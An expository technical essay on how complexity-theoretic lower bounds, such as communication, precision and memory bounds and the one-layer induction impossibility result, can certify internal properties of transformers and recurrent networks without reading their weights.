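# What Computational Lower Bounds Can Certify About the Inside of a Neural Network

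## How a lower bound can say something about a network's inside

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, so no programmer wrote the algorithm that the finished network runs. Interpretability research tries to recover that algorithm by studying the weights and the intermediate values. Computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve, offers another way to learn some of the same things. Many of its theorems are *lower bounds*, proofs that every device of a given kind needs at least a stated amount of some resource, such as memory or communication, to do a task. If a network of that kind does the task, it must use at least that much of the resource internally, and we can conclude this without examining its weights or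 intermediate values.

The inference has four steps:

1. The network does task *f*. (An observation.)
2. The network belongs to architecture class *C*. (A fact about its design.)
3. No member of *C* that lacks property *M* can do *f*. (A theorem.)
4. Therefore the network has *M*.

We call such an argument a *certificate* and *M* a *forced conclusion*. The logic is contraposition, so only the premises can be wrong. Observers see a network answer only finitely many questions, and whether they can establish step 1 at all is a separate problem. Step 2 requires knowing the network's depth, width, and number format, and which parts can pass information to which. Step 3 requires a theorem about exactly that class, and mathematicians have proved few such theorems.

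This kind of argument does not require reading the network's weights. That is useful because developers of commercial models often keep the weights secret, and published weights are hard to study because there are so many of them. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts parameter counts in the trillions and says that people still have to treat large language models largely as black boxes. A developer could disclose the layer count, the width and the number format while keeping the weights private, which would give an outside auditor who can only send queries the design facts needed for step 2. However, a forced conclusion holds for every network in *C* that does *f*, so it cannot distinguish between two such networks that do the task in different ways. It therefore usually leaves open a network's *mechanism*, the particular algorithm and encoding it uses.

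### Transformers and recurrent networks

Essentially all large language models are *transformers*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a transformer as a network that takes a text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. A fixed number of layers then transforms all these vectors in parallel.

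Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, every position *i* scores every position *j* by comparing a "query" vector computed at *i* with a "key" vector computed at *j*. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, where the weight of *j* is e^(score of *j*) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all positions. Position *i* then receives the weighted average of the "value" vectors from all positions. One such unit is called an *attention head*, and a layer runs several in parallel. In the feed-forward part, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

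Both parts add their results to the vector already at the position, and researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. Models that generate text also use *causal masking*, which lets a position receive values only from itself and earlier positions. Information moves between positions only through attention. This makes the architecture tractable for proofs, because counting the bits that attention can carry accounts for all the information that moves between positions.

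The quantities that matter below are the depth (number of layers), the number of heads *H*, the width *d* and the precision *p* (bits per number). The product *Hdp* recurs in the theorems because it limits how many bits one position can receive through attention in one layer. The text length *n* is not included because the same weights are used for ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

A *recurrent network* is simpler. It reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size state at each token. That state holds everything the network retains from the text so far.

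A small change in how a class of networks is defined can change what the class can compute. One example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Hahn proved in 2020 that constant-depth transformers cannot compute parity if each attention head must pick out exactly one position. Two years later, Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that computes it with ordinary soft attention. Real language models also use soft attention, so an auditor cannot apply Hahn's theorem to them.

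### Bits exchanged, depth and size

In a basic problem in communication complexity, Alice holds a string *y* of *m* bits and Bob holds a string *z* of *m* bits. Alice sends Bob a message, and Bob must then say whether the strings are equal. If the message has fewer than *m* bits, there are fewer possible messages than strings, so Alice must send the same message for two different strings *y* and *y′*. If Bob holds *y*, he gives the same answer whether Alice holds *y* or *y′*, and he is wrong in one of those cases. Alice therefore needs to send at least *m* bits.

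To turn this into a statement about a network, we give Alice part of the input and Bob the rest, then count how much information the architecture can carry between them. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as a round of messages and the width as setting the bandwidth. Suppose a single layer has one head that carries one number per position, and the last position gives the answer. That position receives a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Alice's tokens contribute one partial sum to the numerator and one to the denominator. If each partial sum has *p* − 1 bits, she sends only 2*p* − 2 bits, one too few for strings of length 2*p* − 1.

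*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) proves that the threshold is exact. For a suitable encoding of the strings as tokens, a one-layer transformer with *p* bits of fixed-point precision can decide equality at length 2*p* − 1, and one with *p* − 1 bits cannot. So if such a network correctly compares all pairs of 15-bit strings, it must use at least 8 bits of precision. This certificate is complete but adds little, because anyone who knew the architecture would probably also know the number format.

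*Depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, takes log2(1,024) = 10 rounds. No arrangement of two-input adders needs fewer, because after *t* rounds a result can depend on at most 2^*t* of the inputs.

*Size* is the total number of gates or, for a network, units. The tree still contains 1,023 adders. A depth bound means little without a limit on size, because a table with one row for every possible input computes any function in a few steps. For a 300-bit input, such a table has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

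A lower bound on width can serve the same purpose as one on size. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) study a family of retrieval tasks, indexed by a number *m*, in which the network must find the stored item that matches a query. One softmax head solves the task with width proportional to *m*. If every head averages uniformly over the text, a transformer with *D* layers and *p*-bit numbers needs width of order 2^*m* / (*D*(*p* + *m*)). A narrow transformer that solves the task for large *m* must therefore have at least one head that does not average uniformly.

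### Why transformers lie within TC0

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the circuits that solve them. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops. Each input length *n* has its own circuit, whose size may grow only polynomially in *n*. *TC0* contains the problems that such circuits solve at constant depth with AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. A gate may take any number of inputs, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *NC1* contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates solve at depth proportional to log *n*. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but it is not known whether the reverse holds. Altabaa and colleagues still treated the claim that the two classes differ as a conjecture in October 2026.

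The depth a circuit needs depends on which gates it uses. Adding *n* numbers with two-input adders takes log2 *n* rounds. Majority gates can add *n* numbers, multiply *n* numbers together, or perform division in constant depth, as Chiang (2024) explains in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*.

A transformer performs these same operations. Each layer multiplies vectors, takes exponentials (which a truncated series approximates well enough), sums over *n* positions and divides. A threshold circuit of constant depth can do each of these, so it can imitate a layer, and a fixed number of layers still has constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used this kind of argument in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* to prove that transformers with logarithmic precision, meaning a number of bits proportional to log *n*, lie within TC0. The assumption is fairly realistic, since at a context length of 256,000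 tokens log2 *n* is about 18, not far from the 16-bit formats in common use. Chiang extended the result to precision that grows polynomially in *n*, so more digits would not help much. With a constant number of bits the class shrinks further, to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates.

Containment in TC0 limits what transformers can compute, because some problems appear to lie outside TC0. Chiang's example is evaluating a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Transformers can check that the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is among the hardest problems in NC1. Unless TC0 and NC1 are equal, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in a single pass for formulas of every length. This limit applies only to a single pass, because a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back is not necessarily limited to TC0.

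The containment alone implies very little about one finite model because it is *asymptotic*, describing what happens as *n* grows without limit. At any fixed *n*, a large enough network could store a lookup table, as Altabaa and colleagues point out. If the conjecture is true, a given transformer must start to get formulas wrong at some length, but the theorem doesn't give that length, which could exceed the context window. Finding it would take a *concrete* bound, with explicit numbers, like the 8 bits for 15-bit strings. The retrieval theorem is not concrete in this sense. At *m* = 20, with four layers and 16-bit numbers, its formula gives a width of about 7,300, but only up to an unspecified constant factor, so the theorem would still be true if the real threshold were 73.

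Membership in TC0 also does not mean that a transformer will manage a task. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 tasks and compared the results with the predictions of seven theories. If "in TC0" is read as "easy", 17 of the 19 tasks should have been easy, but this reading matched the results on only 10. Parity is in TC0, yet the networks failed to fit even their training examples, which suggests an obstacle in training rather than a limit of the architecture. A failure is therefore hard to interpret. A certificate avoids this difficulty because it starts from a network that does the task and so was evidently able to learn it.

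Yuan and colleagues make the opposite mistake. Just after citing the TC0 bound, they list multi-digit addition among the things that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute. The bound doesn't support this, because addition is well inside TC0. Chiang notes that adding two numbers does not even require majority gates.

### What a bound may depend on

Formula evaluation illustrates a *conditional bound*, one that holds only if some unproved conjecture is true. One widely used conjecture of this kind was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-variable clauses, needs time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational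 Complexity, 2026) gives examples of results that had rested on the hypothesis, including a 2^Ω(*n*) bound on the time to find large cliques in a graph. The implication "if the hypothesis holds, then cliques are hard" is still valid, but it no longer establishes the bound. A certificate built on such a result would have failed that week, even though the network had not changed.

*Unconditional* bounds avoid this risk, but few exist for transformers. According to *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026), proofs for a single layer typically use communication complexity, while other lower bounds use reductions to another model of computation, so they may depend on that model's unproved assumptions. As of February 2026, Chakrabarti and colleagues knew of only one unconditional bound for several layers, by Chen, Peng and Wu, and it depends on causal masking. That limitation matters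 little to an auditor of language models, because those models have causal masking. A comparable bound for transformers without it would be hard to prove, because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it would also settle questions about constant-depth circuits that known techniques have not resolved.

The other thing to check is how many errors a bound allows. A *worst-case bound* covers only devices that are right on every input, and trained networks rarely are. In the Equality problem, if a tester draws pairs of 15-bit strings at random, a device that always answers "different" is right 99.997% of the time, and Alice sends no bits. If half of the test pairs are equal, that device is right only half the time, but the fifteen-bit bound still fails for devices that make a few errors. A device that compares only the first ten bits gets every equal pair right and errs on about one in a thousand of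 the unequal ones, and Alice sends ten bits instead of fifteen. An *average-case bound* also covers devices that err on a stated share of inputs drawn in a stated way. Testers can only measure accuracy, so a certificate for a real network ought to rest on an average-case bound, which is harder to prove.

### Four strengths of conclusion

Even a sound certificate can establish more or less, and four grades are worth keeping apart.

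The weakest conclusion is that the network used at least a certain amount of some resource, such as bits of precision, sequential layers or width. The 8-bit certificate is of this type. An overseer learns from it how much precision the network used, but not what the network used it for.

A stronger claim is that *some information is present* at a particular place in the network. The equality argument also shows this. The values that cross from Alice's half must differ for each of the 2^*m* strings she might hold, so in principle someone could reconstruct her string from those values alone. The theorem doesn't give a method for doing this, and the encoding may be unreadable with any existing tool.

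A stronger certificate can *exclude a class of algorithms*. For narrow transformers, the retrieval theorem rules out every procedure in which all heads average uniformly. Many different algorithms may still remain possible.

The strongest conclusion is that the network must use one particular algorithm. To prove this, a theorem would have to rule out every alternative within the architecture, including lookup tables. A construction does not rule out alternatives, though it can seem to. Chakrabarti and colleagues showed that *p* bits suffice for equality by designing a network that compares the first halves of the two strings in the numerator of the attention fraction and the second halves in the denominator. A trained network that passes the same test at that precision may do something else.

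## What a recurrent network's memory must hold

A recurrent network must keep whatever it will need from earlier text in its fixed-size state. Suppose it reads a beginning *u* and then a continuation *w*. Its output after *w* depends only on *w* and the state that *u* left behind. If a different beginning *v* left the same state, the network would give the same answer to *uw* and *vw*. So if the task requires different answers to *uw* and *vw*, any recurrent network that does the task must be in different states after *u* and after *v*. This holds whatever the network's weights are and however long it computes on each token.

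### Counting the states a task needs

Two beginnings are equivalent if every continuation requires the same answer after both. Equivalence sorts all beginnings into classes, and the network needs at least one state per class. With *k* classes, the state must hold at least log2 *k* bits. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, *k* states are also enough. A machine can store just the current class, because that class and the next token together determine the next class. If there are infinitely many classes, no machine with finite memory can do the task for inputs of every length.

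For parity, the beginnings of an input fall into two classes, those with an even number of ones and those with an odd number. One bit of memory is therefore necessary and sufficient, even for an input of a million bits. Tracking the order of five shuffled objects takes 120 classes, or about seven bits.

Copying requires far more memory. The network reads *n* bits and a signal to repeat them, then writes them out, reading back each output bit before writing the next. If two strings first differ at bit *k*, and each is continued with the signal and their shared first *k* − 1 bits, the correct next output is bit *k*, which differs between them. All 2^*n* strings therefore belong to different classes, so the state must hold *n* bits.

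### Networks that make mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the network is always right. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a version for copying that allows failures. The network's state when the signal arrives determines everything it will write, so a network with *S* possible states can write at most *S* different strings. If all *D*^*L* strings of *L* symbols are equally likely, it copies at most a fraction *S*/*D*^*L* of them correctly. Copying every string of 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet takes about 1,410 bits of memory, and copying only one in a thousand of those strings still takes about 1,400.

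That bound counts only strings copied without error. A network that gets each of 1,000 bits right 90% of the time might almost never get a whole string right, even though it stores much of the information. If someone can recover each of *n* random bits from the state with error rate *e*, the state holds at least (1 − *H*(*e*))*n* bits, as Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues proved in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*. Here *H*(*e*) = −*e* log2 *e* − (1 − *e*) log2(1 − *e*) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about an event of probability *e*.

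The proof counts bits of uncertainty about the string, which number *n* before the state is read. If each recovered bit is wrong with probability *e*, at most *H*(*e*) bits of uncertainty remain about each true bit, and so at most *H*(*e*)*n* about the whole string. The state must supply the difference, and a state of *s* bits can supply at most *s* bits of information, so *s* must be at least (1 − *H*(*e*))*n*.

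If the error rate *e* is 0.1, *H*(*e*) is about 0.469, so with *n* = 1,000 the state must hold at least 531 bits. The minimum rises to 919 bits at a 1% error rate and falls to zero at 50%, which is guessing. Because *H* is concave, the bound still holds when *e* is the average error rate over all positions, which a tester can estimate from random strings. It is therefore an average-case bound, which suits real networks.

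Storing 800 bits and guessing the other 200 would get about 900 right, but an encoding by Ambainis and colleagues achieves the same error rate with close to 531 bits. It uses a set of codewords chosen so that every string lies within about 100 bits of one of them, and stores only the number of a nearby codeword. The number of bits it needs beyond (1 − *H*(*e*))*n* grows only as log *n*, so there is little room to improve the bound.

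### Trained networks on parity

The theorem requires a network to keep different classes apart, but not to merge beginnings that belong to the same class. To see whether training merges them anyway, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 units to report the parity of every string of up to ten bits, starting from small random weights. Throughout training they recorded the network's state after each string, and counted two states as one if they were closer than a hundredth of the states' standard deviation.

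At first the states formed a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string, so the network had in effect memorised its training set. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the merged states formed a closed, finite set, the error fell simultaneously for strings of every tested length, up to 10,000 bits. All 103,460 pairs of strings whose states merged required the same outputs under every continuation.

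Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why states merge even though the training objective does not directly reward merging. If two nearby states require the same outputs and one already produces them, moving the other closer reduces the error. With too little data or larger initial weights, networks fitted the training strings perfectly but kept the tree and scored at chance on strings of 100 bits. Tasks built from random machines with up to seven states gave similar results.

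Even the network that generalised kept many more than two states. A standard algorithm for merging duplicate states reduced them to the two-state parity machine, but the network's state still carried information about the input that is not needed to compute parity. The lower bound allows this, and the networks that only memorised satisfy it too. A state of 100 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 3,200 bits, and tracking parity requires only one. An overseer cannot use the bound to determine what else a network has kept.

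### Copying in practice

In early 2024, Jelassi and colleagues found that recurrent models were much worse than transformers at copying. They compared transformers with Mamba, a *state-space model* (a kind of recurrent network that can be trained in parallel). At about 160 million parameters each, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, did not learn the task at that length. When the models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, the recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Among pretrained models, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at looking up numbers in a phone book of 70 or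 more entries.

The memory bound explains only part of this failure, because the large Mamba models had not learned during training to use all the memory they had. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that these models had enough room for texts they failed to copy.

Another experiment fits the theory better. The models had to find a short key in a string and output what came after it. When the key comes after the string, the network has to store the whole string, and the recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key comes first, the network only has to store the key and detect it in the string, and the recurrent models handled longer strings perfectly. These models are now old and small, but the bound applies to any later design with a fixed-size state.

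### A transformer's stored keys and values

A transformer avoids the fixed limit because its memory grows with the text. While generating, it keeps a *key-value cache*, which stores every layer's key and value vectors for every earlier token. All information about earlier tokens reaches the next token through this cache, so the counting argument also applies to the cache. A transformer that copies *n* random bits must hold *n* bits of information about them in the cache.

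Recording which of 50,000 tokens stood at a position takes 16 bits, a very small part of the space available in a key-value cache. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the cache holds one key and one value per token for each key-value head in each layer. With 32 layers and 8 such heads per layer, each of dimension 128, that makes 65,536 numbers per token, or about a million bits at 16-bit precision.

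Some bounds come closer to the cache's real size, but they apply to algorithms that reproduce the output of attention, whatever the task. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that any such algorithm needs memory proportional to *nd* bits for *n* tokens with *d*-dimensional vectors, provided *d* is at least of order log *n*. In their proof, Alice has a table of *n* × *d* bits. She gives the algorithm *n* nearly perpendicular keys, with the rows of her table as values, and sends Bob the contents of its memory. Bob then enters a query vector of large magnitude in the direction of key *i*. Softmax puts almost all the weight on row *i*, so Bob can read any bit in it. If he is right nine times in ten, the entropy bound implies that the memory holds at least 0.53*nd* bits.

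Real keys and queries allow a smaller cache than the ones in that proof. In *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured three models with 8 billion parameters and found that, excluding the first token, queries rarely line up closely with any key. Under these conditions, methods that shrink the cache by keeping only some of the tokens need to keep about e^(0.6*R*²) of them instead of about e^(*R*²), where *R*² is the maximum key length times the maximum query length, divided by √*d*. With lengths of 15 and *d* = 128, the number drops from over 400 million tokens to about 150,000, ignoring factors that the theorem does not fix. The lower bound does not cover methods that keep every token but store each in fewer bits.

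A certificate needs a bound for a task. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a transformer that runs temporal-difference learning on data in its context. This algorithm estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation in an environment. To reproduce its first *L* rounds of estimates exactly, the transformer must store an amount of numbers proportional to *nk*, where *n* is the number of situations and *k* is the dimension of the space that the successive updates span. The proof assumes that the stored numbers vary continuously with the data, because otherwise a single exact real number could encode any amount of information.

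Requiring exactness also affects how much memory is needed. In one test with *k* at its maximum, a context accurate to 0.01 took 88.7% less memory than the algorithm's usual summary statistics.

### Information that is present but hard to read

The entropy bound does not restrict how a network encodes its memory. Suppose we change a copying network so that it encrypts its state after each token and decrypts it before reading the next. The network has as many states as before and gives the same answers, so it still meets the bound, but its stored state looks like noise.

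*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that captures the difference. It measures how much better the best predictor in a chosen family, such as all linear predictors, can predict a quantity with the data than without it. If the family contains every possible predictor, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information, which the entropy bound constrains. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot decrypt it.

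Ordinary training can also produce encodings that simple tools fail to read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs, another recurrent design, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. They then trained *probes* to recover the sequence from the network's state at the end of the input. Probes are small models that predict something about the input from a network's internal values.

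| Accuracy in Csordás and colleagues | 48 units | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network repeats the sequence | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 2% | 4% | 98% | 100% |
| Purpose-built probe | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest networks use the same directions for a token at every position and mark its position by magnitude, storing later tokens at smaller magnitudes. The network outputs the token with the largest magnitude, subtracts it when it comes back as input, and can then read the next one. A linear probe tries to read all positions at once, so it gets only the sum. The researchers found only this encoding in networks of 48 and 64 units, and they did not test whether large language models use anything similar.

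By the counting argument, the network can repeat only what its state contains, so the 1% had to reflect a fault in the probe rather than the sequence's absence from the state. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for the sequence in separate directions for each position, then in pairs of neighbouring tokens, and finally in scale.

A successful probe provides a way to read the information on new inputs, which the theorem does not. It can also find information that the task does not require, such as the leftovers in the parity network. But a powerful probe may do some of the computation itself, for instance by computing parity from a state that stores only the raw string. A probe also does not show that the network uses the information it finds. To check this, Csordás and colleagues swapped one token for another in the state, at the right scale, and the 64-unit network then output the edited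 sequence 87% of the time.

An auditor who can save a network's state and restart the network from it can test for the information that the state must hold without using a probe. As in the proof, the auditor can feed in the continuation *w* and check the network's answer. This works however the network encodes its state, but only for the distinctions that the auditor thinks to test.

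## Why one attention layer cannot continue a repeated pattern

A transformer's key-value cache holds the whole text, but in one layer a position can read only a single weighted average of it per head. That is too little for the *induction task*, which comes up all the time in language modeling. The task is to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. In the string c a b d a e c a, the last earlier a is the fifth token, so the answer is the sixth, e. If a story has mentioned Ilse Brandt, a model that solves this task can complete the name the next time "Ilse" appears.

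A single layer has trouble because the two halves of the pattern are at different positions. The final a can attend to the earlier a's, but those positions contain only an a. The answer is one position later, and nothing there records that an a came before it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns this into a lower bound on the size of any one-layer transformer that does the task.

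### The INDEX reduction

The proof uses a communication problem called INDEX. Alice holds *k* bits, and Bob holds a number *i* between 1 and *k*. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing *i*, and Bob must then name her *i*-th bit. Her message must be at least *k* bits long, for the same reason as in the equality problem. If it were shorter, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them when asked for a bit where they differ.

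If a one-layer transformer solves the induction task for texts made of the symbols 0, 1 and "?", Alice and Bob can use it to solve INDEX. They build a text of *n* = 2*k* + 1 tokens in which Alice's bits take the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except for a "?" just before the bit he wants and another at the end of the text. If Alice holds 1001 and Bob wants the third bit, the text is 0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?. The only earlier "?" is the fifth token, so the correct output is the sixth token, Alice's third bit.

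Bob needs the network's output at the final position, but he doesn't know Alice's tokens. As in the equality argument, each head's output splits into separate sums:

(*A* + *B*) / (*Z*_A + *Z*_B)

Here *A* and *Z*_A are the parts of the numerator and denominator that come from Alice's positions, and *B* and *Z*_B are the parts that come from all other positions. Alice can compute *A* and *Z*_A alone because, in a single layer, the score and value at each of her positions depend only on the token there, its position and the final token, which is always "?". For each head, she sends Bob the average *A*/*Z*_A and the logarithm of *Z*_A. Bob adds his own sums, divides, and runs the rest of the network.

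With *h* heads, dimension *m* and *p*-bit precision, Alice's message has at most *C* · *hmp* bits for some constant *C*. It must have at least *k* = (*n* − 1)/2 bits, so *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. This bound holds for any position encoding and any feed-forward part after attention, because Bob can compute whatever function the network applies to the heads' outputs. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant dimension and about log *n* bits of precision.

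### Numbers for a real layer

The theorem gives only a proportion, but its proof contains enough detail to work out a threshold. The smallest language model that Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained has 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer and 16-bit numbers. To let Bob recover the heads' outputs to *p* bits, Alice rounds her numbers to 3*p* bits after the binary point. The averages can be as large as 2^*p*, which adds about *p* bits before the point. Each number therefore takes about 4*p* = 64 bits, and her message is

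12 heads × (64 + 1) numbers × 64 bits = 49,920 bits.

A layer of this size cannot solve the induction task once *k* exceeds 49,920, which means texts of about 100,000 tokens or more.

This calculation uses a dimension of 64, the size of a head's output. In Sanford and colleagues' model, each head outputs a vector of the network's full width, which would be 768 here. In an ordinary transformer, a head outputs 64 numbers and a fixed matrix, which Bob can apply himself, expands them to 768. Using 768 in the formula would increase the message to 590,592 bits and the threshold to about 1.2 million tokens. The calculation also assumes that no value exceeds 2^16. The model's number format, bfloat16, allows much larger values, so a strict certificate would need a separate limit on them.

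Sabry and Belz trained their models on texts of at most 1,024 tokens. At that length, the theorem does not rule out that one of these layers could do the whole task.

Trained one-layer networks fail far earlier. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) studies a close relative of induction in which the text lists key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys, and the network must produce the matching value. With 10 pairs from a vocabulary of 20 tokens, the best one-layer network was right 22% of the time. With 100 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000, every one-layer network tested scored below 1%, which is no better than picking one of the listed values at random.

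The lower bound does not explain the failure at 10 pairs, because even the narrowest network tested satisfies it. Hampe and colleagues proved that *hdp* must be at least (1/3)*N* log2 *N* for a vocabulary of *N* tokens, which is 29 bits for *N* = 20. A network with one head and four numbers per position meets this requirement at 8 bits per number. They also showed that a single head of width 2*N* + 2 can solve the task by packing the entire text into the vector at the final position, with one coordinate for each token. A large feed-forward part then does the search. An auditor who wants to prove that a network used two layers has to rule out this brute-force method, which is possible only if the text is long enough. The experiments suggest that networks, at least small ones, don't learn this method in training.

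In another condition, Hampe and colleagues put each key and its value in the same position. One layer then learned the task for 100 pairs with over 99% accuracy, at widths of 16 and 32. The texts contained the same information as before, so the task had been hard because keys and values were in separate positions.

### What a successful two-layer network must have done

Suppose a two-layer network with layers of this size solves the induction task on texts of 100,000 tokens. If the first layer's attention moved no information between positions, each position would enter the second layer with a vector computed only from its own token and position. The theorem allows any such starting vectors, so the network would count as a one-layer transformer, which cannot do the task at this length. The first layer's attention must therefore move information between positions. The second layer's attention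 must too, because removing it would also leave a one-layer transformer. For a 12-layer network, the same reasoning shows only that at least two layers move information between positions.

The entropy bound for random bits extends the worst-case theorem to networks that make mistakes. This bound applies because Alice's message does not depend on which bit Bob wants. If the network is right 90% of the time on random bits and random choices of *i*, the message must have at least 0.531*k* bits. The threshold for our layer then rises from 100,000 to about 188,000 tokens.

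The conclusion also depends on the architecture. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, changed attention so that each head mixes every position's key and value with those of the position before. This adds four parameters per head. One layer with a single head can then solve the induction task exactly, since the key at the answer's position can describe the preceding token. The proof no longer applies because Alice now needs Bob's tokens to compute her scores. In their experiments, a standard one-layer network of width 1,024 struggled to learn the task, while a standard two-layer network and the modified one-layer network learned it perfectly. They also trained language models of up to 19 billion parameters with this change. An auditor who mistook such a model for a standard transformer could wrongly conclude that an earlier attention layer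 must have moved the information.

### The induction circuit and its alternatives

Researchers had found a two-layer mechanism for this task by inspection before anyone proved that one small layer is not enough. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give a clear example. They trained a network with two attention layers, one head in each and no feed-forward parts, to recall the label that followed an item earlier in the text. Its weights show the following steps:

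1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and copies that token's vector. This is a *previous-token head*.
2. In the second layer, the final item looks for a position that carries a copy of the same item. It finds the label that followed the item and copies it to the output. This is an *induction head*.

Together the two heads form an *induction circuit*. Muşat and colleagues proved that training a simplified version of the network changes only 19 independent quantities. Three of them make up the circuit, and a network in which only those three could change learned the task slightly faster. This is direct evidence about the mechanism at a scale where the theorem does not constrain the network. Their first network had room for 32 positions, while the theorem's threshold is about 8,300 tokens even for a single head of dimension 64 with 16-bit numbers.

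The circuit is consistent with the theorem's conclusion, but so are other algorithms. For example, the final token could use the first layer to find the position of its most recent earlier copy, and the second layer to read the token one position later. In this version, no label receives information about the item before it, and only the final position gains information from the first layer. Both algorithms move information in both layers, so the theorem does not determine which one a network uses. Nor does it determine how much of the preceding text a network compares. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can match the last *k* tokens for any *k*, instead of only the last one.

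Large language models use several copying routes in parallel. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. One set of heads attends to the next token to be copied, as in the induction circuit. Another set attends to the end of the next word and copies its meaning, even if the word spans several tokens. They disabled each set by replacing its outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the token-level heads destroyed the copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Disabling the word-level heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but not the copying of random tokens. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention. With 32 token-level heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied word for word.

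A tester who sees only a model's outputs therefore cannot tell which method it used to repeat an English sentence. The theorem's test texts are arbitrary bits, so they resemble the random tokens more than the sentence.

Finding induction heads by inspection does not show whether a model depends on them. Sabry and Belz added short repeated sequences to the training data of some models, which made their induction heads more active. They then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction behaviour. Models trained only on natural text lost the most ability to learn from examples in the prompt. In the others, the extra induction activity was apparently more redundant. A lower bound on what the whole network must do cannot show which heads are redundant.

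### Combining two facts

The same counting argument applies to questions that combine facts from a prompt. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that lists people's mothers and then people's professions, and asks for the profession of John's mother. In general, there are two functions *g* and *f* on *n* items, and the network must output *f*(*g*(*x*)) at the position of *x*. Attention from that position can retrieve the sentence naming Helen as John's mother, but the same layer can't then use her name to look up her profession.

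In the proof, Faye knows *f*, Grace knows *g*, and both send messages to Xavier, who needs the answer. Everyone knows *x*. Even if Grace tells Xavier *g*(*x*), he still needs one entry from Faye's list of the values of *f*, and Faye doesn't know which one. There are *n*^*n* possible lists, so she must send at least *n* log2 *n* bits to guarantee that he can recover the right entry. A layer with *H* heads of output dimension *d* carries only *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits from her, because each head needs *d* numbers for her part of the numerator and one for her part of the denominator, at *p* bits each. If *H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log2 *n*, the layer must get some prompts wrong.

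For the 12-head layer, *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, and *n* log2 *n* first exceeds this at *n* = 1,218. So a prompt with two lists of about 1,200 facts each is too much for the layer. This assumes that each of Faye's sums fits into 16 bits. With 64 bits per number, as in the induction calculation, the threshold rises to about 4,150 facts per list.

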